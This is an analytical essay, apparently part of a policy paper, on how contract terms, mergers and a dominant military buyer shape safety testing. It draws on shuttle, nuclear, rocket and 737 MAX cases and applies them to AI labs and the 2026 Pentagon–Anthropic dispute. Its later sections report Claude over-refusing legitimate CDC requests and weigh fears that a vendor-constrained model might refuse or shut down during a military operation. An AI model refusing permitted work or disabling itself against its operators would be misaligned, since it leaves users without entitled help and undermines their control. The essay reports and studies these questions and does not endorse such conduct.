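Two of the best-documented cases of cost-plus contracting in dangerous work come from NASA's space shuttle. In 1973 NASA chose the chemical company Thiokol to develop the shuttle's solid rocket boosters under a "cost-plus-award-fee" contract worth an estimated $800 million. NASA set part of the fee by grading Thiokol's work. On the cold morning of 28 January 1986, a seal in one of the boosters failed and the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

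The night before, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching in the cold, and its managers at first agreed. The managers changed their minds after NASA officials challenged the advice. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for President Reagan, concluded in 1986 that they had done so "in order to accommodate a major customer".

The cost of caution probably doesn't explain this decision. Waiting for warmer weather would have cost Thiokol very little, so the right side of the testing condition was close to zero. A firm in that position would go ahead only if R were negative by more than the expected loss from an accident. The managers must therefore have expected the customer to punish caution, or else badly underestimated the danger. The Commission's finding supports the first explanation, although the managers may also have persuaded themselves that the seals would hold.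 Thiokol later gave up $10 million of its incentive fee, a modest direct penalty.

In 1996, NASA tried to tie a contractor's fee to safety when it combined much of the work of running the shuttle into one contract with United Space Alliance, a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Rockwell. Under the terms the Columbia Accident Investigation Board described in 2003, the company had to pass a set of safety "gates" before it could earn any performance fee. It kept 35 percent of any cost savings, and NASA kept the rest.

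If extra spending reduced the fee at the same rate, b was 0.35. In the example with R at zero, the right side would be 3.5 + 1 = 4.5 against 5 on the left, so the test would barely be worth running for the company. At a 50 percent share, the right side would be 6 and the company would skip it. The safety gates should also have raised R above zero, because the company could lose its fee by failing them.

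The loss of the shuttle Columbia on 1 February 2003 is a poor test of those terms because the foam that damaged its wing during launch came from the external fuel tank, which Lockheed Martin supplied under a separate contract. The Board also gave more weight to years of budget cuts, pressure to meet a deadline for the International Space Station, and NASA's reduced ability to check its contractors' work.

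Two accidents with no comparison group cannot show whether cost-plus contracts make contractors safer or more dangerous. But Challenger shows that repaying a contractor's costs is not enough to make it cautious when it believes its customer wants to go ahead.

### Nuclear plants that lost their cost-based prices

American nuclear power provides evidence closer to an experiment. Regulators used to set electricity prices to cover most utilities' costs, an arrangement that resembles cost-plus. When some states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies, which had to sell power at the market price. For those reactors, b in the testing condition rose from near 0 to 1. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

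Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at reactors that utilities sold with the change over the same period at those they kept. This "difference-in-differences" method removes any nationwide trend, along with lasting differences between the two groups. Safety improved at the sold reactors, which had fewer fires, unplanned power changes and serious enforcement actions, and exposed their workers to less radiation. Hausman cautions that the estimates are noisy because such events are rare. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had found that the sold reactors' output also rose, by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year in total.

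Hausman's explanation is that unsafe events force a plant to shut down. A reactor is cheap to run once built, so at market prices each day offline means a large loss of profit. A regulated utility bore less of that loss. The sales therefore raised L as well as b. In the example with R at zero and b at 1, the firm runs the test only if the threat of a shutdown raises L from 100 to at least 220.

In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they regarded as problems in the data and methods of this research and found a much smaller reduction in initiating events (unplanned emergency shutdowns). The reduction was no longer statistically significant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. The evidence that competition made reactors safer is therefore weak, but neither analysis found the increase in danger that the simplest theory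 of skimping would predict.

The result may not carry over to AI. Hausman stresses that it depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and frontier labs in the United States have no comparable regulator. The study also could not measure the risk of a catastrophe, which matters most and for which a plant's owner has only limited liability. Hausman warns that an owner expecting to close a plant soon might skip repairs. A lab about to replace a model could be in a similar position, since it has little future income from the old model to protect.

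But labs resemble the independent power companies in one respect. Many of their customers pay by the token, a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes, so a lab earns that money only while its model is running. If an accident forced the lab to withdraw the model, those payments would stop at once. Under a cost-plus contract, the Pentagon might instead keep paying the engineers while they fixed the problem.

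### How the Pentagon pays AI labs now

The labs' public military deals differ greatly from Thiokol's. OpenAI's June 2025 award was a fixed-price prototype agreement, so b was 1 for any test done only for that project. If the Pentagon chose the prototype's maker competitively and the prototype succeeds, the law allows it to award a production contract without another competition. This resembles Rogerson's sequence, except that the development stage is now fixed-price too. The Pentagon initially committed only a small fraction of the award's ceiling, so most of OpenAI's potential gain lay in later work.

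Labs have also sold licenses to the government at nominal prices. In August 2025 OpenAI agreed to provide ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year, and Anthropic offered Claude for the same price. A dollar cannot pay for serving the model, let alone testing it. These offers make sense only if the labs expect to earn the money back from later contracts or other customers, and that prospect is a weaker version of the same prize.

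US purchasing law also bars cost-plus contracts for commercial products. As long as the Pentagon buys roughly the same model that a lab sells to everyone else, it will normally pay a fixed price per license or per token. An April 2025 executive order pushed further in that direction by telling the Pentagon to prefer commercial products and flexible agreements of the kind OpenAI received.

A merger with a traditional prime could move some of a lab's work onto cost-plus terms even if the Pentagon never changed its contracts with labs. Suppose Lockheed Martin bought a lab and had the lab's engineers develop guidance software for a new missile under a cost-plus contract. Federal accounting rules generally value work that one part of a company does for another at cost, except for commercial products, so the Pentagon would repay the lab's expenses as part of the missile program. The lab might also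 lose access to the prototype agreements it uses now, which favor companies that have not worked under the Pentagon's full cost-accounting rules. If the merger meant the lab no longer qualified as one of those companies, it would usually need a partner that did, or have to pay a third of the cost itself. A merger with a newer contractor would change less. SpaceX built much of its launch business on fixed-price contracts, and Anduril likes to develop products with its own money and sell them finished.

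For a general-purpose model, the effect on b would be small in any case. Auditors allow the Pentagon to pay only its share of a cost that also benefits other customers. If government work accounts for about 5 percent of a lab's revenue, as Dubach estimated for OpenAI, and auditors divide costs in that proportion, b would fall only to 0.95. Contractors have also long been able to recover, as overhead, part of the cost of research they choose themselves, but the amount again depends on how much of their work is for the Pentagon. For b to fall to 0.4, the military would have to account for 60 percent of the lab's work. The lab would still have commercial customers who might pay for visible safety, so R would not fall to zero.

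The shift would matter most for models that a lab built only for the military. There the Pentagon might repay the whole cost of a test, which is the one clear way merging with a prime could make a lab more careful. But the merger could also make the model part of a bid for a missile that might bring in $2 billion of profit over its production life, far more than an independent lab would make from a software contract. If a safety test delayed the bid by a month and cut its chance of winning by one percentage point, the delay would cost the company an expected $20 million on top of the usual $1 million. The right side of the condition would then be 21 and the left side 5, so the company would skip the test even though the Pentagon was paying for it.

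## Safety records after mergers of rocket and aircraft makers

Carril and Duggan had no safety data, so their study cannot show whether the merged contractors became more careless. But rocket and airliner failures are public, and official investigators have closely examined several that followed mergers. The rockets discussed here carried satellites and no crew, so their safety record is how often they put a satellite in the right orbit.

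### The launch failures of 1998 and 1999

On 12 August 1998 a Titan IV, then the Air Force's largest rocket, exploded about 40 seconds after launch from Cape Canaveral with a spy satellite aboard. Investigators found damaged insulation on its wiring and concluded that short circuits had most likely caused the explosion, according to SpaceDaily's *Titan Accident Report Released* (1999). Two more Titan IV missions failed in April 1999. *Assured Access* (Spires, 2021), a history of Air Force rocketry, traces one failure to a wrongly taped cable that stopped an upper stage from separating, and the other to a misplaced decimal point in the software. The three failures cost nearly $3 billion, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Titan 4 failures blamed on engineering, workmanship* (1999). Boeing's new Delta III rocket also failed twice in this period while carrying commercial satellites.

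Both companies had recently been through mergers. Lockheed Martin built the Titan, which had belonged to Martin Marietta until the 1995 merger with Lockheed. Boeing acquired the Delta rockets when it bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997.

The Air Force appointed a panel under retired general Larry Welch to conduct what became known as the Broad Area Review. The panel noted that Atlas, Delta and Titan rockets had failed 12 times in 200 launches over twelve years, but five times in the latest 25. At a failure rate of 6 percent, a given set of 25 launches would include five or more failures about 1.5 percent of the time. But the Air Force ordered the review because it had noticed a bad run, so the calculation should cover all eight separate sets of 25 in the 200 launches. The chance that at least one of them would look this bad is about 11 percent. Bad luck is therefore an unlikely explanation,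 but it can't be ruled out.

Welch's panel blamed errors in engineering and workmanship, then looked into why nobody had caught them. The Air Force was about to replace the Titan, and the panel thought officials and contractors had begun to treat the program as if it were already closing. Lockheed Martin had made large cuts to the Titan's engineering and quality staff. The Air Force's own support staff had shrunk by nearly two-thirds in five years, so fewer people outside the company were checking its work.

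Vic Whitehead, then the Lockheed Martin vice president in charge of launch systems, rejected this account. He told Spires that experienced people had made simple errors, and that 20 to 30 separate reviews had cleared the first Titan that failed. A Lockheed executive had an obvious interest in denying that the company had been careless. Still, if that many reviews missed the damaged wiring, a few more inspectors might also have missed it.

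Lockheed Martin also commissioned its own inquiry, led by A. Thomas Young, a former president of Martin Marietta. The company's summary listed weak accountability, lapses in quality, the loss of experienced staff and poor management of suppliers (Lockheed Martin, 1999). Young told reporters that the team had found "too much emphasis on [reducing] costs", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Finds Deep Flaws in Key Lockheed Unit* (1999). Peter Teets, the company's chief operating officer, conceded that Lockheed had perhaps cut corners. Warwick reported in *Flight International* that Lockheed had recently combined its quality-control unit with the unit that made sure problems were corrected. Young's team criticized the change, and the company agreed to separate the units again.

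Boeing's reviewers reached a different conclusion about the Delta III. Boeing (1999) announced that a committee led by Sheila Widnall, a former secretary of the Air Force, had blamed mistaken engineering assumptions and poor communication between the rocket's designers and builders, and had concluded that cost and schedule pressure played no part. Boeing chose the reviewers, which is a reason for some caution, but Lockheed also chose its own, and they were much harsher. Widnall also said that Boeing had underestimated how hard it would be to develop the Delta III, a new rocket, from the older Delta II, and a new rocket can fail for that reason whoever owns the company.

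### How much the mergers contributed

In 2002 the Pentagon asked Young to lead a wider inquiry into its space programs. The resulting Defense Science Board report, *Acquisition of National Security Space Programs* (2003), concluded that cost had replaced "mission success" as the main concern in managing the programs. It traced the trouble to six changes in the 1990s: falling budgets, purchasing reforms that weakened government oversight, a greater willingness to take risks, a commercial space market that grew less than expected, a growing number of military users with new demands, and industry consolidation.

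The task force wrote most about the government's own failings. At the Air Force center that buys rockets and satellites, authorized posts for officers in engineering and management fell from 1,428 in 1992 to 856 in 2003, while posts for lieutenants, the most junior officers, rose from 76 to 315. A policy of leaving whole systems to the contractor had reduced the government's role from checking the work ("oversight") to keeping informed about the contractor's checks ("insight"). The task force also heard that contractors and officials had recognized problems but not reported them, because they believed senior officials did not want to know. This was a safety failure even where the engineering was sound, because disclosure is itself a safety practice.

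The task force wrote only a few sentences about the mergers. Some specialized suppliers disappeared or came close to it, and winning each large contract became a matter of "life or death" for the remaining companies. Bidders responded with extremely optimistic estimates of cost and time. The task force found that, from the day the contract began, a typical program was likely to cost 50 to 100 percent more than planned. A manager with no spare money and a fixed deadline could stay within the plan only by accepting more risk, for example by cutting back on tests.

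It is surprising that a merger would harm safety this way, because a firm with fewer rivals should be under less pressure to hurry. But falling budgets had also reduced the number of contracts, so each one mattered more to the surviving firms. If a merger halves the number of rivals but makes the prize four times as valuable, W, the monthly cost of delay, may rise.

Mergers may also have driven away experienced workers. In June 1999 Whit Peters, the acting secretary of the Air Force, described a working theory that the companies had lost knowledge through both retirements after the Cold War and consolidation in the industry. He suggested that veterans used to catch problems that the written procedures missed, but admitted that "all of this is a guess" (Hoffman 1999, *AirForce Confident About US Launch Capability*). None of the reviews separated workers who left because of a merger from those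 who left for lack of orders.

The inquiries were not fully independent of each other either, because Young led both the Lockheed review and the Pentagon task force. Young had also been a senior executive at one of the companies that merged, and retired from Lockheed Martin in 1995. Someone with that background would know the industry unusually well, but might be somewhat reluctant to blame the merger.

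The record after 1999 is better evidence about the effect of ownership, because the companies stayed merged while the Air Force changed how it supervised them, putting engineers back into the program and making responsibilities clearer. All 11 Titan IV launches from 2000 until the rocket's retirement in 2005 succeeded. That doesn't prove much, since a rocket with 95 percent reliability would succeed 11 times in a row more often than not. The Delta II's record is more convincing, with 100 straight successes by its last flight in 2018, almost all of them after Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas. A rocket with 95 percent reliability would succeed 100 times in a row less than 1 percent of the time. So a merger does not prevent a company from running a very reliable rocket, at least when the rocket is mature and its engineers know it well.

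Lockheed's contract may have mattered more than its merger. In the task force's example, each launch costs $500 million and the government spends another $25 million on each to raise the chance of success from 90 to 95 percent. Over 20 launches, the government breaks even, spending $500 million to save one $500 million launch. Lockheed lost $29 million of a possible $37 million in bonuses after the August 1998 explosion, according to the Los Angeles Times. If that were its whole loss, cutting the chance of failure by five percentage points would be worth $1.45 million to the company, and it would spend the $25 million only if the government repaid at least 94 percent. Its real loss was larger because its reputation also suffered, but $1.45 million is far less than $25 million.

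A year after the task force reported, Young said that mission success was "back as the primary focus", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Report shows space programs improving*. By then Teets, the former Lockheed executive, was in charge of the Air Force's military space programs and had changed its purchasing policy in response to the task force. He soon had to decide what to do about a rocket market with too few customers.

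### United Launch Alliance

In 1998 the Air Force awarded contracts for two new families of rockets, Boeing's Delta IV and Lockheed Martin's Atlas V. It had planned to choose one company, but forecasters expected enough commercial launches to support both. Those forecasts were far too high, and by 2003 the Pentagon's estimate of the program's cost had risen 77 percent in a year, mainly because commercial customers were no longer sharing the expense.

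Competition had also led to misconduct. Investigators found that Boeing held nearly 25,000 pages of Lockheed's confidential documents. The Air Force suspended three Boeing divisions from government contracts for 20 months and transferred seven of Boeing's launches to Lockheed. In May 2005 the two companies announced they would combine their government rocket businesses in a joint venture called United Launch Alliance (ULA), which began work in December 2006.

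United Launch Alliance, the joint venture between Boeing and Lockheed, created a monopoly. The Department of Defense (2006) told the FTC that its policy was to oppose combinations that severely reduced competition, and that this one raised both competition and national security issues, but it still supported the venture. According to *FTC Approves Creation of United Launch Alliance*, the department argued that a single workforce would make fewer mistakes because it would launch more often, and that combining the two companies' technologies would also help. The department wanted to keep both rockets flying so that if a fault grounded one, the other could still carry its satellites. FlightGlobal's *DoD gives go-ahead to Boeing/Lockheed joint venture* reported that it accepted that prices might rise.

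The Federal Trade Commission deferred to the Pentagon's judgment that the security benefits outweighed the harm, and did not try to restore competition between the two rockets. The commission's final terms, set out in its *Decision and Order* (2007), dealt with side effects and did not require ULA to keep its rockets reliable. ULA had to treat all makers of government satellites alike. Companies bidding to deliver a satellite already in orbit had to give rival launch services equal consideration. Boeing, Lockheed and ULA also had to protect confidential information from competitors that they received.

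The Pentagon paid for reliability through its contracts. In March 2006, shortly before ULA began, it moved both companies to cost-plus terms that gave officials full access to their cost records. Each company had one contract for launches and another for facilities and staff, so its engineers would stay employed even if a satellite was late. In the testing condition, these terms lower b, the company's share of a test's cost. Having no rival also lowers W, while L rises because ULA could lose the confidence of almost its only customer after a failure. The condition therefore predicts that ULA would test a lot.

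The record fits that prediction. Spires reports that by 2011 the Atlas V had flown 23 successful missions and the Delta IV 13, and describes the program's launch record as perfect until it was renamed in 2019. The official count excludes some problems. A test flight of the largest Delta IV in 2004 left its dummy satellite short of its planned orbit, and in 2007 a leaking valve on an Atlas V left intelligence satellites in a lower orbit than intended, though their owner classed the mission as a success.

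Even without those blemishes, rockets that were 95 percent reliable would have 36 successes in a row about 16 percent of the time. The additional years of success make luck a much weaker explanation. But the merger can at most have helped preserve the good record, which began when Boeing and Lockheed were still competitors and the first Atlas V and Delta IV flew in 2002. By then the Air Force had responded to the Broad Area Review by adding inspections and engineering support, which substantially raised its costs. Thomas Moorman, a retired general who had helped plan the rockets, said in 2006 that the country had not had a launch failure since those changes.

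The Pentagon paid heavily for ULA's services. In 2010 another panel under Welch praised the attention to reliability but severely criticized the Air Force for buying launches one at a time, with separate payments for overheads. Officials predicted that costs would grow at an unsustainable rate. After SpaceX began competing for the same work, ULA announced in 2016 that it would cut the starting price of an Atlas V launch from $180 million to $109 million. SpaceX charged the Pentagon about $90 million for a Falcon 9. For heavier satellites, ULA charged at least $350 million for its largest Delta IV, while SpaceX agreed to $130 million for its Falcon Heavy.

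ULA answered that it sold reliability and "schedule certainty". Two SpaceX failures gave this claim some support. A Falcon 9 broke up in June 2015, a month after the Air Force had certified the rocket for military satellites, and another exploded on its launchpad in September 2016, destroying an Israeli satellite. But SpaceX launched 39 times over the next two years. ULA also kept its clean record after announcing a price cut of almost 40 percent, which suggests that a good part of the old price had not been paying for reliability.

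### Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and the 737 MAX

Boeing made most of its money from airliners when it bought McDonnell Douglas, which depended far more on military aircraft. The deal therefore looks more like a commercial AI lab joining a defense prime than either rocket merger does. An important difference is that the commercial company was the buyer.

Many critics trace Boeing's later troubles to its merger with McDonnell Douglas. Harry Stonecipher, who had run McDonnell Douglas, became Boeing's president and later its chief executive. In 2001 Boeing moved its headquarters from Seattle, near its airliner engineers, to Chicago. In 2004 Stonecipher told the *Chicago Tribune* that the aim had been to run Boeing like a business rather than a great engineering firm. The critics argue that executives who cared mainly about costs and the share price gradually took over from engineers, and that the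 737 MAX was the result.

The 737 MAX is an updated version of an airliner Boeing first sold in the 1960s. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing everyone aboard both planes. In each case a sensor gave a false reading, and a flight-control program called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left the program out of its pilot manuals.

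Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* in September 2020, after a long investigation. They put much of the blame for the plane's problems on competition with Airbus, which had begun selling a more fuel-efficient version of its small airliner. Boeing risked losing American Airlines, an important customer, and chose to update the 737 quickly instead of designing a new plane. The new engines were larger and sat farther forward, which affected how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate.

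The same pressure gave Boeing a financial reason to disclose less about MCAS. Airlines wanted their existing 737 pilots to fly the MAX without costly simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a rebate on every plane if regulators required it. Telling regulators and pilots more about MCAS could have led to that requirement. The House investigators concluded that Boeing had withheld important information, including a simulator test in which one of its own pilots reacted dangerously slowly to an MCAS malfunction. In the terms of the testing condition, R was negative for this kind of openness, since customers would have paid less for a plane that visibly needed more training.

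The investigators also blamed the regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets a manufacturer's employees approve parts of a design on its behalf, because it lacks the staff to check everything itself. Boeing paid these employees and managed their careers, so they had reason to worry about slowing a project down. The investigators found that some knew of problems and did not report them, and that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected.

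Neither explanation rules out the other, or the critics' theory. Competition from Airbus explains why Boeing was in a hurry in 2011, and weak oversight explains why nobody stopped it. The merger could plausibly explain why Boeing's managers responded to the pressure so badly, but Boeing launched the MAX 14 years after the merger, under James McNerney, a chief executive who had come from General Electric and 3M. Dennis Muilenburg, who was in charge when the planes crashed, had spent his entire career at Boeing. Large American companies that had not bought a weapons maker also commonly emphasized costs and shareholders, so Boeing might have changed in much the same way without McDonnell Douglas.

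Boeing's merger with McDonnell Douglas left Boeing and Airbus as the only two Western makers of large airliners, although McDonnell Douglas had already become a weak third. Boeing still had reason to hurry, because any large order it lost would now almost certainly go to Airbus. Airlines tend to keep buying the type of plane their pilots already know, so losing a customer could mean losing it for decades, and that can make two firms compete as hard as three.

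A group of experts that the FAA convened under a 2020 law reported on Boeing's safety culture in February 2024, a few weeks after a panel blew out of the side of a MAX in flight. The group found a "disconnect" between what senior managers said about safety and what other employees understood. Boeing had reorganized the unit that approves designs for the FAA, which made interference harder, but managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs. These findings support the claim that Boeing's safety culture was poor, but they do little to show where that culture came from, because the group assessed the company as it was at the time.

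### What the cases share, and the limits of the comparison

All of these companies had merged, but their safety records differ widely, and sometimes the same company did badly and then well. The results track the amount of independent checking more closely than they track mergers. Before the Titan failures, the Air Force had cut the staff who supervised its contractors, and the FAA had delegated much of its work on the MAX to Boeing's employees. During the years when Atlas V and Delta IV had a clean record, the Air Force employed people to look for mistakes and paid the companies for the time it took to correct them. This suggests that if an AI lab joined a prime, the number of competent outsiders who can examine its models would matter at least as much as who owns it.

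This pattern could still be misleading. These cases are famous for either a series of disasters or a remarkable run of successes, and the dozens of other defense mergers that produced no inquiry might have quite different safety records. Falling budgets also encouraged companies to merge, pushed the Air Force to cut its staff and led experienced engineers to retire, so a rise in failures in the late 1990s would be expected even if the mergers had done no harm. Finally, serious failures are so rare that a handful of them can make a careful company look unsafe.

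None of the three mergers was vertical, as a prime buying a lab would be. Boeing and McDonnell Douglas both made airliners and military aircraft, and ULA combined two rocket businesses that sold to the same customer. Reliability was also easy to judge, since the Air Force usually knew within hours whether a rocket had worked. A buyer may not discover for months that an AI model gives bad advice in unusual conditions, so rewarding a lab for care, as the Air Force rewarded ULA, would be much harder.

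To study rocket and aircraft makers the way Hausman studied nuclear reactors, researchers would need data on many more companies, including some that stayed independent through the same budget cuts. A similar study of frontier labs is not yet possible, because only one of the four main American labs has merged with a defense contractor.

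## How a dominant military buyer can reward or punish caution

United Launch Alliance built reliable rockets for an Air Force that wanted reliability, paid for it and employed people to look for mistakes. A dominant customer can also make a supplier less careful, because it largely sets R, the term in the testing condition for what buyers pay for visible safety.

### How one buyer sets quality as well as price

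The lone buyer in a monopsony can hold prices down, and it can also choose what it gets for the money. Suppose the Pentagon is the only customer for a military AI system and makes the supplier a final offer, naming a price P and a level of care s. The system costs the supplier C(s), and its engineers could earn a profit of u on other work. The supplier accepts if

P − C(s) ≥ u

The Pentagon has no reason to pay more than it must, so it offers P = C(s) + u. If the system is worth V(s) to the Pentagon, its net gain is V(s) − C(s) − u, and it specifies the level of care s that maximizes this gain. Harm to other people affects the choice only to the extent that the Pentagon cares about it.

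Here is an example with invented numbers, in millions of dollars, where u is 10.

| Version of the system | Cost to the supplier | Worth to the Pentagon | What the Pentagon keeps | Benefit to outsiders | Last two columns together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic testing | 60 | 100 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Thorough testing | 70 | 115 | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| Thorough testing, with limits on use | 70 | 95 | 15 | 30 | 45 |

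The Pentagon orders a system with thorough testing but no limits, although a version with limits would do more good overall. In a market with many buyers, a supplier could sell the version with limits to customers who wanted it, but here it must drop the limits or give up the sale.

A supplier's commercial customers can protect its limits even when the military buyer dislikes them. Suppose the supplier also sells to the public and would lose $25 million in commercial business by dropping the limits. The Pentagon would have to make up that loss, so without limits it would keep only $10 million from thorough testing or $5 million from basic testing. It would do better to accept the limits and keep $15 million.

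The example also assumes that the Pentagon can see how much testing the supplier does. If it can't, a supplier paid $80 million for the thorough version could do only basic testing and keep an extra $10 million. If the Pentagon foresees this, it will offer $70 million and get basic testing, even though it would have paid for thorough testing. Carril and Duggan thought the Pentagon's buying power had kept costs steady after the 1990s mergers, but that power can improve quality only where the Pentagon wants better quality and can recognize it.

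When the Pentagon pays nothing extra for visible care, R is 0, and the firm in the base case runs the test only if the Pentagon repays most of its cost. Even full repayment may not be enough if the Pentagon dislikes what the test might lead to. Suppose the test has an even chance of revealing a weakness that would force the lab to ask for a limit on how the military uses the model. If the lab expects that request to cost it $14 million in lost business, R is −7. The left side falls to −7 + 5 = −2, which is less than the 1 that the delay costs, so the lab has a financial reason not to look for the weakness and skips a test that the Pentagon would have paid for in full. With the cost repaid, any R below −4 has the same effect.

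### What the Pentagon has asked for

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reports that it set up seven projects, including one to use AI agents in everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. The strategy ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of "imperfect alignment", which means models that do not reliably do what people intend. So a lab that delays a release to fix such a problem is giving up speed for something this customer has said it values less.

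Hegseth also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by early July. The clause lets the military use a model for anything legal, so a lab with stricter standards than the law could no longer write them into the contract. Defense One noted, however, that the strategy did not explicitly withdraw the Pentagon's older preference for meaningful human control over weapons.

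Developers can also train a model to refuse requests. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a contract document, which the government released under a freedom of information lawsuit, included a request for OpenAI to provide a model with "minimal refusal rates". Both sides had signed an agreement on 6 February to an expanded version of the contract with the same number, P00003.

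OpenAI says that the released document was an early draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the final contract omits it. A government lawyer told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The public evidence doesn't settle what OpenAI signed, but it does show that the Pentagon wanted this wording, since OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed it.

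A buyer can have good reasons to want fewer refusals. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An army doctor whose questions about nerve agents were refused would have the same complaint. A low refusal rate becomes dangerous when the model also stops refusing requests it should refuse, and a target for the overall rate does not distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones.

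President Trump's national security memorandum of 6 June 2026 was more mixed. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes it as a change from the administration's earlier hands-off approach. The memorandum requires testing, evaluation and validation of AI systems across the national security agencies, and it bans unlawful surveillance of US citizens with advanced AI. It also allows the government to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act in ways "inconsistent with" its policy.

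The memorandum could raise R for testing and lower it for refusal. It directs agencies to test for qualities a military buyer would want for its own purposes, such as reliability and confidentiality. A lab may win business by showing that its model is reliable, but may lose it by concluding that the model should not do a certain job. The same test can lead to either result, and the lab doesn't know which beforehand.

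The Pentagon can check some of this work. Before it approves a new Claude model, the department and outside cloud companies run their own evaluations, comparing the model's responses to realistic prompts with responses from earlier models and from people. But the Pentagon has had few specialists in this area. GAO found that the department had filled only three of ten authorized "responsible AI" positions by February 2026, and that its council on the subject did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

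### Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best evidence of how it treats a supplier that sets limits. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history, mostly from undisputed facts.

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. The two prohibited uses were mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. These limits were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the military asked Claude to do.

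For about two years the Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company one of its four AI prototype agreements. But in the fall of 2025 it told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two limits.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research and engineering. Amodei wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic based both conclusions on its training and testing of the model, so its limits came partly from the kind of safety work covered by the testing condition.

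On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised these concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept, or the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that bars a company's products from military systems. Although this threat treated Claude as a danger to national security, Hegseth said the government might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits.

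Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI reached its agreement to supply classified systems that same day. In a memo to Anthropic's staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March under two laws.

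The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and said the two sides were "very close". That is hard to reconcile with a sincere belief that Anthropic might sabotage military systems.

The Pentagon still had a serious argument, because a commander who depends on a model during an operation cannot stop to negotiate with its maker. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An Anthropic executive then questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports in the court record connect to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the executive's questions raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software.

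Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. A commander who broke one of the two promises would have risked a legal dispute, but Claude would have kept running. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

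The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief on the Pentagon's side in the appeals court. Its lawyer, Joel Thayer, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he argues that a company should not build its product into military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations", because voters can remove officials but not executives. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose a different supplier, but it doesn't by itself justify punishing the old one.

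### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because Congress had assigned challenges under one of the two laws to the federal appeals court in Washington. Lin, in San Francisco, suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation under the law assigned to it. The court weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing military purchases during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

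Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. The law in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system, and Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic's risk level had risen partly because the company was increasingly hostile in its dealings with the press.

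On 25 September the appeals court ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. The second law, passed in 2018, covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though he accepted that the company's intentions were noble. Katsas also addressed Anthropic's lack of access to installed models, reasoning that the company shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the possibility that a constrained model would shut down unexpectedly during an important operation.

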